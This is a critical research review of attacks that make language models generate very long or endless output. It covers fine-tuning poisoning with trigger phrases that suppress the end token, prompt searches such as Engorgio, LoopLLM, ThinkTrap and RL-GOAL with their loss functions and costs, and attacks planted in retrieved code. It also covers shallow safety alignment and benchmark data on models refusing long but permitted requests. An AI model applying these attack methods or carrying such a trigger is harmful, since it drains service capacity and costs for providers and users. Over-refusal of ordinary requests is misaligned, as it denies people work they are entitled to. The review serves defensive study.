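*Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2024) proved when a loop becomes permanent at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy and h is always either 0 or 1. Suppose an answer opens with b tokens and then repeats a cycle of c tokens, and the model's context window holds only the last w tokens. If the output follows this pattern for b + c + w tokens, the cycle will repeat forever. By then the window contains only the cycle, and the model has generated one full cycle from that state. Each new window is identical to the one c tokens earlier, and without randomness the same window always leads to the same next token. A window full of the cycle is a fixed point, the mathematical term for something that a procedure turns back into itself.

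Sampling at random from all tokens should eventually end a loop, because even a tiny chance of stopping comes up in time. Many services instead use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set level, say 90%, and discards the rest. Once the next token in the loop passes 90% by itself, it is the only one left, so the chance of stopping is zero, even at a high temperature. Self-reinforcement is most harmful here because each repetition pushes the loop's tokens closer to that level.

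Hammouri and colleagues put each of 100 random words into one prompt template and ran it at temperature zero. The prompt produced a loop for 97 words each on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, 91 on Gemma 2 9B, 44 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also measured the probability of each chosen token on GPT-4o and found that it approached 1 as the loop continued, so self-reinforcement isn't confined to small open models.

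However, calling GPT-4o "non-halting" is an inference, because its answers stopped at a cap of 4,096 tokens, far short of the 128,000-token window that the theorem requires them to fill. A run at temperature 1 with a window of about 8,000 tokens gives better evidence of endless output, since the loop continued for more than 250,000 tokens. The theorem also assumes that old text drops out of the window as new text arrives. Anthropic's service instead ends an answer that fills the window, so an answer there could never meet this condition, though it could still be very long.

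### How fine-tuning teaches a model when to stop

A raw language model continues text, and little makes it stop. It learns where answers end from fine-tuning, a later round of training on example answers. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on 125 plain requests for very long output, such as counting to 16,000. Every model averaged under 2,000 tokens because it either declined or stopped early. The researchers suspected that the models stopped at about the length of the longest answers in their fine-tuning data.

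To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine normal examples and one long, repetitive example, and varied the length of the repetitive one. The longer it was, the longer the model's answers were when asked to repeat something. When the example reached the length cap, answers to such requests rose from an average of 489 tokens to 16,384, the model's output limit. The training cost less than a dollar. Answers to ordinary questions hardly changed in length or quality, so a routine quality check would have missed the problem.

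However, the model seems to have learned only that repetition doesn't end, not a general rule about length. It repeated whatever word a user asked for but ignored the requested number of repetitions, and its answers to other kinds of long requests did not get longer.

Gao and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls the training procedure and plants a trigger phrase in 1% of the examples. Simply deleting the end token from those examples did almost nothing to three of the four open models they tried. (The fourth, Mistral 7B, went from 125 tokens to 2,843.) The likely reason is that deleting it removes an example of stopping without supplying an example of carrying on. So they added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

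L₁ = (1/K) × (log h₁ + log h₂ + … + log h_K),

where h₁ to h_K are the end token's probabilities at each of the K positions in the example. L₁ is the logarithm of their geometric mean. To lower that mean by a factor of 47, the ratio of 6,000 to 128, training has to bring L₁ down by about 3.8. The attack went further. When the trigger appeared, average lengths on one set of test questions rose from between 117 and 153 tokens to between 13,658 and 16,384. The weight on the new term mattered a great deal. On Llama 2 7B, a weight of 0.001 had no effect and 0.01 gave 13,580 tokens.

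The study shows that fine-tuning can change when a model stops without changing much else. Its results are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-4o's cap was about an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's and a current fine-tuning service might not accept such an example.

### Does safety training reach the end of a refusal?

If a model learns when to stop, does it learn to stop after a refusal? The most relevant work is about harmful answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B before and after safety training. It measured how much the predictions of each model's two versions differed at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small after that.

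Safety-trained Llama opened 96% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the version without safety training to begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When they forced the safety-trained version to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time. After further training on examples that switch from a harmful opening to a refusal, it did so 3% of the time.

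Later work is consistent with this account but qualifies it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between tokens 20 and 100, so shallowness results from the training method and is not inevitable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that if one inserts the tokens that normally open the model's turn, the model's internal state distinguishes harmful text more clearly the deeper the answer goes. The model apparently still detects the harm even when this doesn't change its output. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) addresses a different kind of concentration, in a small number of neurons.

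Safety training may determine only how a refusal opens, with everything afterwards, including the end token, following patterns learned in the rest of training. The model would then stop after a sentence or two if the refusals in its fine-tuning data were short, and go on if they came with explanations and alternatives. One of the Llama refusals that Qi and colleagues quote ran to 325 tokens. On this explanation, a refusal would continue when safety training had produced the opening but nothing afterwards made stopping likely.

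This is only a hypothesis. Qi and colleagues measured harm, not length. They compared the two versions on harmful answers, so the small gap at later tokens doesn't show how safety training affects the later tokens of a refusal. Safety training might well raise the chance of stopping there. Their requests were all harmful, so the results don't cover refusals of oversized requests. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that refusals are as long as those in the fine-tuning data, however deep the safety training goes.

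An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give the same refusal opening to a model before and after safety training and compare the end token's probability at the end of each sentence. They could then vary the length of the refusals in the training data and see whether the model's own refusals change in length to match. Both steps are feasible on open models, but for a large commercial model, only the company that trained it has the earlier version and the training data.

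## Experiments that search for inputs producing long outputs

An attacker who can't retrain a model can still look for a prompt that makes it unlikely to stop. Nobody knows in advance which words lower the end token's probability, so researchers use a program that repeatedly changes a few tokens in a candidate prompt and keeps the changes that improve its score. The program can calculate which changes are likely to help if it has white-box access, but with black-box access it often has to rely on the length of the answers alone.

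### A repeated greeting

In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, an early white-box study, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used a search method built for jailbreaks to find 64 tokens that would keep Llama 2 7B Chat writing. They searched for the prompt that made the model most likely to open with a two-word greeting repeated 24 times. This worked better than the obvious objective of suppressing the end token.

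Normal answers averaged 128 tokens, and the longest in 50 trials was 178. Under attack, answers averaged 6,019 tokens, and the longest was 7,382. With greedy decoding, the average was 14,613. Once the model had left its usual chat format, it wrote gibberish that didn't end, rather than just repeating the greeting. The greeting therefore seems to have worked mainly by moving the model away from the kind of text in which fine-tuning had taught it to stop.

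This was one small model from 2023, running without a strict cap, and Geiping and colleagues concede that their set-up should have had one.

### Engorgio: lowering the chance of stopping everywhere

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, returned to the end token. Their white-box search, Engorgio, tries to minimise

h₁ + h₂ + … + h_S,

where S is the maximum length of prompt and answer together, and each h is the end token's probability at one position. This is a sensible target, because the chance of getting through all S positions without stopping is at least 1 minus the sum. If the sum is 0.05, at least 95% of answers reach the cap.

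That guarantee holds only if the model writes the text for which the program calculated the probabilities. The program can adjust all S positions, but the attacker sends only the first 32 tokens and the model has to generate the rest. Dong and colleagues therefore added a second term, which favours sequences in which the model gives each next token a high probability.

The experiments covered 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. Six were base models, trained only to continue text, and seven were fine-tuned to follow instructions. The length cap was usually 1,024 tokens, and the baseline was 100 ordinary requests. On LLaMA 30B, with a cap of 2,048, the mean length including the prompt rose from 622 tokens to 2,019. On Samantha, a fine-tuned 7B model, it rose from 314 to 3,952 with a cap of 4,096. Finding one prompt for LLaMA 7B took under three minutes on a single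 high-end processor.

According to the published summary, outputs became roughly 2 to 13 times longer, but that range depends heavily on the caps on output length. The 13-fold increase came from Samantha, whose answers grew only fourfold with a cap of 1,024 tokens. The base version of Llama 2 7B already reached the 1,024-token cap on 69% of ordinary requests, so the attack could increase its mean output length by only a quarter, even though it succeeded every time.

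Temperature made a bigger difference. The main results for fine-tuned models use a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At 0.7, the share of StableLM's answers that reached the cap fell from 98% to 33%, and Samantha's fell from 90% to 24%. ChatGLM's share stayed higher, at 71%. Most answers were either short or close to the cap, with few in between. This pattern fits the search objective, which makes stopping unlikely along one particular sequence of tokens. A single unexpected token near the start can lead the model away from that sequence.

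The prompts sometimes worked on other models too. Prompts found on Vicuna made Koala reach its output limit 96% of the time, but prompts found on LLaMA 7B, the base model for both, did so only 21% of the time.

### LoopLLM: aiming for repetition

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopLLM*, argue that a prompt's hold over the end token weakens as the answer gets longer. Their attack aims for a loop instead. It adds a short repeated pattern to an ordinary question and then alters the added tokens to minimise

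−(1/N) × (log c₁ + log c₂ + … + log c_N),

where each c is the total probability that the model gives to the pattern's tokens at one step of the answer. The end token doesn't appear in the formula, but it can have at most 1 − c at any step. Once the loop starts, it strengthens itself, so the prompt no longer has to do all the work.

With white-box access, the attack worked on most of the 12 open instruction-tuned models tested. Llama 3.1 8B's mean output rose from 353 tokens to 3,892 under a cap of 4,096, while telling it to answer endlessly produced a mean of only 619. StableLM 3B was the most resistant, averaging 712 tokens under a cap of 1,024. A prompt counted as successful if at least three of its 16 answers hit the cap. This rule is lenient, but it can't have exaggerated the Llama result much, since a mean that close to the cap requires nearly all the answers to be very long.

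The researchers searched for prompts on two small Llama 3 models at once, then sent them to two commercial models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with outputs capped at 2,048 tokens. The success rates were 43% and 37%, but the mean lengths were only 2.7 and 2.0 times normal. If the answers that didn't reach the cap were of normal length, about 34% and 28% of all answers reached it, which is still notable for prompts built without access to the target models.

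Greedy decoding makes small models loop on ordinary text, but it weakened this attack. On GLM-4 9B, the success rate was 68% with greedy decoding and 84% at a temperature of 0.6. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that greedy decoding never enters the loop if another token is even slightly more likely at the start. At a temperature of 1.2, the success rate dropped to 61%, presumably because randomness also breaks loops.

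The same paper contains the closest thing to a replication in this field, its own test of Engorgio, in which the attack hardly worked. On Vicuna 7B, Engorgio's prompts produced a mean of 285 output tokens, compared with 233 for ordinary requests. Dong and colleagues had reported means of 789 and 313 for a Vicuna model of the same size, with a lower cap on output length.

Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy comes from the chat template, the fixed markers that tell a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. When they removed the template from Llama 2 7B, 74% of Engorgio prompts succeeded, compared with 26% for ordinary text. They guess that Dong and colleagues tested plain text completion. But Dong and colleagues describe fitting their prompts into each fine-tuned model's template, so this can't be the whole explanation. Temperature may also be a cause,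 since Engorgio did so badly at 0.7. Whatever the cause, the original figures for fine-tuned models look fragile.

### EOGen: is the search better than luck?

A black-box attacker can't compute any of these formulas. Manu and colleagues tried evolution instead. Their program, EOGen, keeps a population of prompts, each made of three to seven English-like tokens, then recombines the best and changes a few tokens at random. It scores a prompt by

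L − a × (prompt length) − b × (tokens left before the cap when the end token appears),

where L is the answer's length and a and b are fixed weights. A full run takes about 10,000 answers from the target. The targets were Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, and two base models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B. The cap was four times each model's context window.

EOGen's search clearly helped on Phi-3, where the mean over-generation factor was 1.39, compared with 0.51 for random short prompts and 0.96 for a plain request never to stop. It made almost no difference on the base models. Llama 2 scored 0.47 with EOGen's prompts and 0.42 with random ones, and DeepSeek-Coder scored 0.49 and 0.50. These results don't support Manu and colleagues' conclusion that EOGen beats every baseline on all three models, since random prompts scored slightly higher on DeepSeek-Coder.

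EOGen's results may be weak because it scores each prompt on one randomly sampled answer, so it will keep some prompts that got a long answer by chance. On Llama 2, 4.6% of answers to random short prompts were at least twice the length of the window. At that rate, 10,000 tries would produce about 460 apparent discoveries. When the researchers retested the prompts EOGen had saved, 4.5% of the answers were that long, about the same as for random prompts.

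In the Phi-3 results, about 52% of answers reached one window (4,096 tokens), 25% reached two and 7% reached four. Roughly half of the answers still running stopped within each further window, as they would if the chance of stopping were constant at about 1 in 5,900 per token. If that continued, practically none would reach 128,000 tokens. An attack that looks severe under a cap of 16,384 tokens might therefore produce little more output under a cap eight times as high, unless it makes stopping less likely as the answer goes on.

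### RL-GOAL and the chat model that always stopped

RL-GOAL, the other attack from Manu and colleagues, does seem to have that effect on one model. It trains a small neural network to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens, and rewards it according to how close the target model's answer comes to a requested length. The researchers trained the network against only the base version of Llama 2 7B. They used it on four models, with 1,000 runs on each and a cap of 16,384 tokens. The table compares the results with runs that had no prefix.

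| Target | Mean tokens without prefix | Mean tokens with prefix | Ratio | Reached four windows with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 1,477 | 8,342 | 5.6 | 28.7% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 369 | 2,055 | 5.6 | 0.0% |
| Phi-3-mini (instruction-tuned) | 2,687 | 11,061 | 4.1 | 46.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B (base) | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.9 | 7.6% |

Phi-3 was affected most, with its over-generation factor rising from 0.66 to 2.70, although the network had never trained on it. On Llama 2 7B, 36% of answers reached two windows and 29% reached four, so about four-fifths of those that reached two also reached four. Those answers apparently became much less likely to stop as they grew longer, as they would if the model were repeating itself in a loop. But a mixture of strong and weak prefixes would produce the same pattern, and the researchers logged only the lengths in this test, so nobody can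 check the text for repetition.

A control using prefixes of random tokens tested whether the training mattered. These prefixes raised Llama 2 7B's mean output to 3,708 tokens, two and a half times the baseline, but only 0.4% of answers reached the cap of four windows. Odd text at the start of a prompt evidently lengthens answers by itself, but the runs to the cap came from what the network had learned.

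In the table, the 7B base Llama model reached four windows in 28.7% of runs, while the 13B chat Llama model did so in none of 1,000, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Chat training may protect a model by teaching it to stop, but this comparison can't establish that because the two models also differ in size.

The experiment can't show that, because three things differ at once. The chat model is almost twice as large, has had chat training, and was given prefixes designed for a different model. Manu and colleagues could separate these effects by running the same prefixes on Llama 2 7B Chat and on the 13B base model, then training a new network against each. They also treat their targets as text-completion systems and describe no chat template, so the chat model may not have run as it would in a chatbot.

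Other results also count against the idea. Phi-3, which has had instruction training too, did worst of all. When LoopLLM attacked Llama 2 13B Chat, the model's answers averaged 7,439 tokens under a cap of 8,192. That cap was too low to test whether outputs could reach four context windows, but the result shows that chat training doesn't stop this model from running on when the attacker can see its internals.

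Whether the chat model resisted RL-GOAL depends on the measure. The prefix multiplied both models' mean output lengths by 5.6. Because the chat model's answers were much shorter to begin with, the prefix added about 1,700 tokens per request to them, compared with 6,900 for the base model. The shorter starting length reduces the provider's bill, but it isn't evidence that chat training made the model harder to attack.

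### AutoDoS: a prompt with a lot to cover

Most of these prompts are gibberish or close to it. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoDoS, which uses language models to write its attack prompts. It expands a question into a tree of increasingly detailed parts, so that a complete answer must be long. The resulting output could be perfectly relevant, so the attack resembles a demanding request more than a malfunction.

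*Crabs* tested AutoDoS on 11 models, mostly with output caps of 8,192 or 16,384 tokens, and compared it with ordinary requests and an earlier attack. Its main result was a more than 250-fold increase in response latency. Longer answers alone can hardly explain this increase, because even a 16,384-token answer is 250 times as long as a normal one only if the normal one has about 66 tokens. The figure probably includes time spent waiting on a busy server, in which case it depends on the server as much as on the prompt.

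Prompts written for one model didn't always work on another. In one case GPT-4o-mini replied with only ten tokens.

### ThinkTrap: nothing but length

ThinkTrap, the black-box attack by Li and colleagues, uses the least information of all. It searches for the list of 20 numbers that produces the longest answer. At each step, it adjusts the list, turns it into a 20-token prompt, sends the prompt to the target and counts the tokens in the answer. Searching over 20 numbers is much easier than searching over the tens of thousands that describe the same prompt inside a model.

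In June and July 2025, the researchers tried this on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and the small Llama 3.2 3B, with answers capped at 4,096 tokens. Each search had a budget of between 10,000 and 100,000 output tokens. The baselines were difficult open-ended questions, the same questions with a request for more detail, and two older searches that swap words. ThinkTrap generally produced the longest answers, though one of the older searches beat it on Llama 3.2 at very low budgets. On four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, ThinkTrap reached the cap within 10,000 tokens. The search cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek R1 and 10 cents on Gemini.

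These numbers are striking, but the search may not be what produced them. A budget of 10,000 tokens covers fewer than three answers at the cap, or ten answers of 1,000 tokens, which is too few for a search to learn much. More likely, these models already wrote very long answers to many nonsensical prompts. It is hard to tell how much the search contributed because ThinkTrap's baselines don't include random 20-token prompts, the comparison that raised doubts about EOGen. The search's contribution makes no difference to an attacker, but it matters to a defender because a weakness that random text exposes is easier to find, and perhaps to train away, than one that takes a clever search.

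Higher temperatures made DeepSeek R1's answers to ThinkTrap's prompts longer, whereas they made Engorgio's outputs on fine-tuned models shorter. Engorgio needs the model to follow one particular sequence of output. ThinkTrap's prompts may instead leave the model reasoning without a clear direction, in which case extra randomness would make it less likely to reach a conclusion.

The attack failed on Llama 2 and several other early models. Li and colleagues attribute this to those models being unable to write long enough answers, but that can't be the reason for Llama 2, which wrote thousands of tokens in experiments by Geiping's team and Manu's team. More likely, output length alone gave the search too little information to guide it.

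ThinkTrap's prompts also worked poorly on most other models. Li and colleagues found prompts using an 8B Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's answers, then tested them on other models. Other models in the Llama family wrote fewer than 800 tokens, as did most unrelated models. Only models fine-tuned on the same R1 answers often exceeded 800, and some exceeded 4,096. The researchers conclude that the weakness comes from the fine-tuning data, which is consistent with the evidence that models learn when to stop from their training examples. But models trained on R1's long reasoning may write at length in response to any prompt, and ruling that out would require testing the same models with ordinary prompts.

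### Two attacks on private servers

Whether long answers deny service to other users depends on the server. Li and colleagues ran the 8B model on their own machine, which had four consumer graphics cards from 2018 (RTX 2080 Ti). They sent it 100 attack prompts at ten a minute, with a cap of 32,768 tokens. Each of the first 40 prompts added about four minutes of computation. Memory use on the busiest card rose from under 4 gigabytes to 8, and after about 80 prompts the memory ran out and requests began to fail. The researchers did not stress-test any commercial service.

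Lower caps helped surprisingly little. A cap of 1,024 tokens was hardly better than none, the service still slowed down badly at 256, and it remained stable only at 128. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the attack is to stop, but it is better evidence of the server's limited capacity. Ten answers a minute amount to 21 tokens per second at a cap of 128 and 43 at a cap of 256. If most answers reached the cap, the server's limit was between those two rates, and ten ordinary 256-token answers a minute would also have slowed it down.

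The paper's best-known claim is that the attack cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. The introduction says this happened on a server with 16 Ascend processors and five requests a minute, but the detailed account of the experiment describes the four graphics cards. In slides for a February 2026 conference, Li and colleagues describe the test as a simulated deployment on a multi-GPU server, with five to ten malicious prompts a minute. It is therefore unclear which hardware produced the 1% figure.

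It is also unclear what the 1% figure measures. Throughput here means tokens per second, and a server busy with long answers is still producing tokens. If the figure is the speed of a single request, 100 requests sharing a machine equally would each get 1% of its capacity even if the server were working normally. The result shows that a small server can become useless to its users at a request rate that many services allow. It can't be applied to a large commercial service, which spreads its load over far more hardware.

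Dong and colleagues ran a similar test with Engorgio on rented cloud processors, using StableLM and a cap of 4,096. In each run, 10, 30 or 100 users, including one, three or five attackers, sent requests at the same time. Other users' requests took no longer to compute, but they waited much longer in the queue, and the system completed far fewer requests per minute. This test had a control group with no attackers, so it is better evidence that the prompts themselves caused the slowdown. It too used a small model on at most four processors.

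### The refusals nobody counted

The main results for all seven attacks consist of lengths, times and cap hits, with no refusal rates. This leaves the failures unexplained, though the omission may seem natural because a string of random words isn't a forbidden request. When an attack gets a short answer, the model may have refused, asked what the user meant or finished its answer. For example, GPT-4o-mini's ten-token reply to AutoDoS is about as long as a curt refusal, but it could equally have been something else.

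Dong and colleagues come closest to examining the replies to failed attacks. They noticed that some of Engorgio's failures at higher temperatures were brief replies saying that the model did not understand. When they put a readable request for a long answer before the searched tokens, the share of StableLM's answers reaching the cap at a temperature of 0.7 rose from 33% to 83%. The same request alone got only 4%. Many of the failures were therefore probably replies saying that the model did not understand. These replies save computation in the same way as refusals, although the model is not refusing on grounds of safety or length. Dong and colleagues suggest training models to give an empty answer to prompts like Engorgio's, but they did not have the resources to try this.

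Lengths alone sometimes put a limit on how many refusals there can have been. In the experiment by Geiping and colleagues, the mean under attack was 6,019 tokens and the maximum 7,382. If a share s of the answers had been no longer than the longest normal answer, 178 tokens, the mean could have been at most

178s + 7,382(1 − s).

For this to reach 6,019, s can be at most 19%, which means no more than nine of the 50 answers. Short refusals were therefore uncommon, even though the researchers used a system prompt known to make Llama 2 refuse too many harmless requests.

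Refusals could account for many more of the responses from Llama 2 13B Chat. Its median response time under RL-GOAL was 14 seconds, or roughly 560 tokens at its average speed. Half of its answers were shorter than that, and any number of those could have been refusals. The chat model may therefore have seemed resistant because it often refused to engage with strange text, or because it usually answered and then stopped. The difference matters to developers because a model that refuses strange text may also refuse a badly typed question from a real customer.

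Geiping and colleagues also searched for prompts that cut outputs short. They found 16-token prompts that made Llama 2 produce the end token immediately, and others that made it refuse, regardless of the preceding text. An attacker who slipped such text into a document could deny service to the user with very little effort, and the provider would save money because the model would generate less text.

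### Code, images and newer models

Later work extends these searches beyond text typed by a user. *DRAINCODE* (2026) plants triggers found by search in code that a programming assistant retrieves while it works. In one example, CodeQwen 7B wrote two correct lines and then continued with unnecessary code until it reached the output cap. The user gets working code but also pays for the unnecessary output. The tests covered four models, and the effect was weaker when the attacker had no access to the target's internals.

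*ChronoPatch* (November 2026) attacks models that read images. It alters small areas of a picture and, like ThinkTrap, learns only from the length of the answer. On four open models, it increased length, delay and energy use, and the answers became repetitive. The effect was still visible on three commercial services with at most 500 queries to each, a twentieth of what EOGen uses on one small model. Seeing only the final answer evidently does little to hinder an attacker, at least for images.

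The text attacks all predate the leading models of late 2026. Old prompts would probably fail on these models, since ThinkTrap's prompts rarely worked even on unrelated models of their own time, but that failure would be little evidence about whether a new search would succeed. A search with a budget of 100,000 output tokens would cost $4 at $40 per million. The attacker would have to cap outputs at a low length while searching, because a single 128,000-token answer would exceed the whole budget. A prompt that reliably reaches a cap of 4,096 tokens may still stop well short of 128,000 when the cap is raised, and so cause only a small part of the possible cost.

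## A benchmark of ordinary requests, with refusals counted

An attacker may not need to search, because anyone can ask a chatbot in plain English for 1,200 trivia questions. BenchOverflow, a January 2026 benchmark by Feiglin and colleagues at the Israeli company DeepKeep, measures how models respond to such requests. Unlike the search experiments, it records whether each answer it scores is a refusal.

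### Nine kinds of long request

The researchers sorted long requests into nine kinds. For each kind, they wrote a description with a few good and bad examples, and GPT-4o used these to generate more than 300 requests. None of the requests contains a jailbreak or a string found by search.

| Kind | What the user asks for | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit forced length | A stated, very large number of items or words | Often reached the cap |
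| Tokenizer stress | Text that takes many tokens for its visible length, such as strings of emoji | Often reached the cap |
| Quote | A whole public-domain text, word for word | Many very long answers |
| Infinite generation | Something with no end, such as an endless poem | Many very long answers |
| Recursive details | A list with several layers of detail for each item | Many very long answers |
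| Change forms | An existing text in another format | Moderate increase |
| Implicit large enumeration | Everything in a vast category, such as all 32-bit integers | Moderate increase |
| Roleplay simulation | Scenes or debates between several characters | Moderate increase |
| Stepwise explanation | Every step of a procedure | Moderate increase |

The researchers drew 100 requests of each kind and sent each one four times to nine models, capping each answer at 5,000 tokens. Three of the models were commercial ones, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a model identified only as Claude Sonnet. The other six were small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also sent 100 everyday prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. That made 4,000 answers per model and 36,000 in all.

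### Long answers, and how long they would have been anyway

Every model wrote more in response to these requests than to the everyday prompts, partly because some of the requests were too long to complete within the 5,000-token cap. A list of 1,200 questions leaves about four tokens per question, so any model that seriously attempts the list will hit the cap. One of the tokenizer-stress requests was for the numbers from 1 to 10,000 written out in words, which would exceed the cap however the tokenizer split them. For requests like these, the benchmark measures whether a model starts and how soon it stops, but not how much it would have written beyond the cap.

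Other requests needed only short answers. The published samples include requests for the Gettysburg Address, which has fewer than 300 words, and the binary form of 29, which has five digits. A 3,000-token answer to either would be a failure of length control, but the length scores don't distinguish such a failure from 5,000 tokens of trivia questions that the user requested.

The average length of answers to everyday prompts also varies a lot between models. Claude Sonnet averaged 310 tokens and GPT-5 averaged 1,933. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, Claude's answers could grow to at most 16 times their average length and GPT-5's to 2.6 times, so length ratios can't be used to compare the two.

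Feiglin and colleagues describe the share of long answers to everyday prompts as low at every threshold. That is hard to square with their own figures for GPT-5, whose everyday answers had a standard deviation of 1,066 tokens. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far below its mean. Here the threshold of 1,000 tokens is 933 below the mean, so

share of answers at or below 1,000 tokens ≤ 1,066² ÷ (1,066² + 933²) ≈ 57%.

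At least 43% of GPT-5's everyday answers must have passed the lowest threshold. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, which may explain some of this. The researchers used each provider's own token count. If OpenAI's count included reasoning tokens, users never saw many of the tokens counted for GPT-5.

### Four runs of the same request

For five of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, answer length hardly changed between the four runs of a request. The other four (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 8B and the two Llama models) sometimes gave both short and extremely long answers to the same request. For a notable fraction of requests, the standard deviation of their answer lengths exceeded 1,000 tokens. A single very long answer can cause this. If three runs stop at 200 tokens and the fourth stops at 5,000, the standard deviation is more than 2,000.

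The cap automatically reduces variation in measured length. Four answers that would have run to 6,000, 9,000, 20,000 and 50,000 tokens all count as 5,000, so their standard deviation is zero. Four short refusals would also vary little. The finding supports the claim that a request which hits the cap once will usually hit it again on those five models, but it doesn't show that the uncapped lengths are predictable.

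The researchers also tested whether the same requests produced long answers on different models. Answer lengths correlated most strongly among the Llama models, at about 0.7, which means the lengths from one model account for about half the variation in another's. The correlations were 0.36 to 0.40 among the Qwen models and 0.23 between the two Gemma models. Agreement was higher for roleplay and stepwise explanations than for endless generation. For requests that specified a length, the correlation between Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B was negative. Llama refused 12% of these requests and Qwen refused 82%, so Qwen may have declined many of the requests that Llama answered at greatest length.

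### Which requests the models refused

The table gives the percentage of answers labelled as refusals for six of the nine models.

| Kind | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit large enumeration | 73.0 | 88.3 | 76.8 | 45.0 | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| Explicit forced length | 10.0 | 28.0 | 58.8 | 12.0 | 82.0 | 78.3 |
| Quote | 5.0 | 80.5 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 44.0 | 62.3 |
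| Change forms | 6.0 | 39.3 | 28.5 | 14.0 | 37.0 | 69.5 |
| Tokenizer stress | 12.0 | 36.3 | 6.8 | 18.0 | 52.0 | 61.0 |
| Recursive details | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| Infinite generation | 10.0 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Stepwise explanation | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Roleplay simulation | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday prompts | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

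Averaged over the nine kinds of long request, GPT-5 refused least, at 13%, and Gemma 2 9B refused most, at 45%.

Most models refused to list everything in a vast category, and they were right to, because such a list is too long to produce. A list of all 32-bit integers, for example, would have 4,294,967,296 entries. At an assumed five tokens each, it would fill about 168,000 answers at GPT-6 Astra's cap of 128,000 tokens and cost around $860,000 at $40 per million tokens.

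A request for 1,200 trivia questions, at 20 tokens each, needs 24,000 tokens. That exceeds the benchmark's cap but is well within the caps of current services, and would cost just under a dollar. Whether to fulfill such a request is a matter of policy, and the models differed most on requests of this kind. GPT-5 refused 10% of requests for an explicit length, while Gemma 2 9B refused 78.3%.

No model refused more than 10% of the requests for endless text, even though an endless poem is just as impossible as a list of all 32-bit integers. This is probably because a poem that stops after a few pages still looks like a poem, while a list of integers that stops at 500 is plainly unfinished.

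The strangest gap was in quotation requests, where Claude Sonnet refused 80.5% and GPT-5 refused 5%. The researchers meant to ask only for public-domain texts, but one of their samples is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which is still under copyright in the United States. Claude may therefore have refused some requests because of copyright, and others may have been refused because it couldn't recall a whole book word for word.

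The refusal rates also look less precise for some models than for others. With 400 answers of each kind, a rate should be a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, and many of the published rates are. But every rate for GPT-5, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B is a whole number. The researchers may have rounded these rates, or the judge may have labelled only 100 answers of each kind. If it labelled only 100, GPT-5's true refusal rate for explicit lengths could plausibly be from 5% to 18%, which is still far from Gemma's.

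### Refusals that keep going

Feiglin and colleagues found continued refusals nearly as long as the cap allowed. In a typical one, the model apologises that the task would take too long, promises a short version and then writes several thousand tokens. Others consist of long explanations, moral commentary or a large part of the task itself.

Refusals to list everything in a vast category were often under 1,000 tokens. But when models refused requests for an explicit length or requests that stress the tokenizer, their responses often ran to 1,000 tokens or more, particularly those from GPT-5, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and the two Llama models.

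These answers are why the researchers warn against relying on refusal rates. The warning is logically sound, but the rates limit how much continued refusals can have mattered. Of the requests for an explicit length, GPT-5 refused 10%, the Llama models 12% and 15%, and Gemma 3 4B 23%. At least 77% of each model's answers were therefore not refusals, and these four models' long outputs came mainly from doing as the user asked. Only Qwen3 4B both refused often (82%) and was reported to keep writing after refusing.

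Gemma 2 9B refused almost as often, and the researchers don't name it among the models with conspicuous continued refusals. Its refusals may well have been short, which would have prevented most of the output.

The paper mostly reports refusals and lengths separately. An appendix charts how often each model refused and still ran past the threshold, which shows where these cases cluster, but the paper doesn't give the mean lengths needed to calculate how much refusals shortened the output.

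### How the judge creates long refusals

Under the judge's instructions, partial fulfilment counts as refusal, so some long answers are long refusals by definition. For example, a model that writes 150 of the 1,200 questions and then labels them a sample has arguably refused, even though it has done an eighth of the work.

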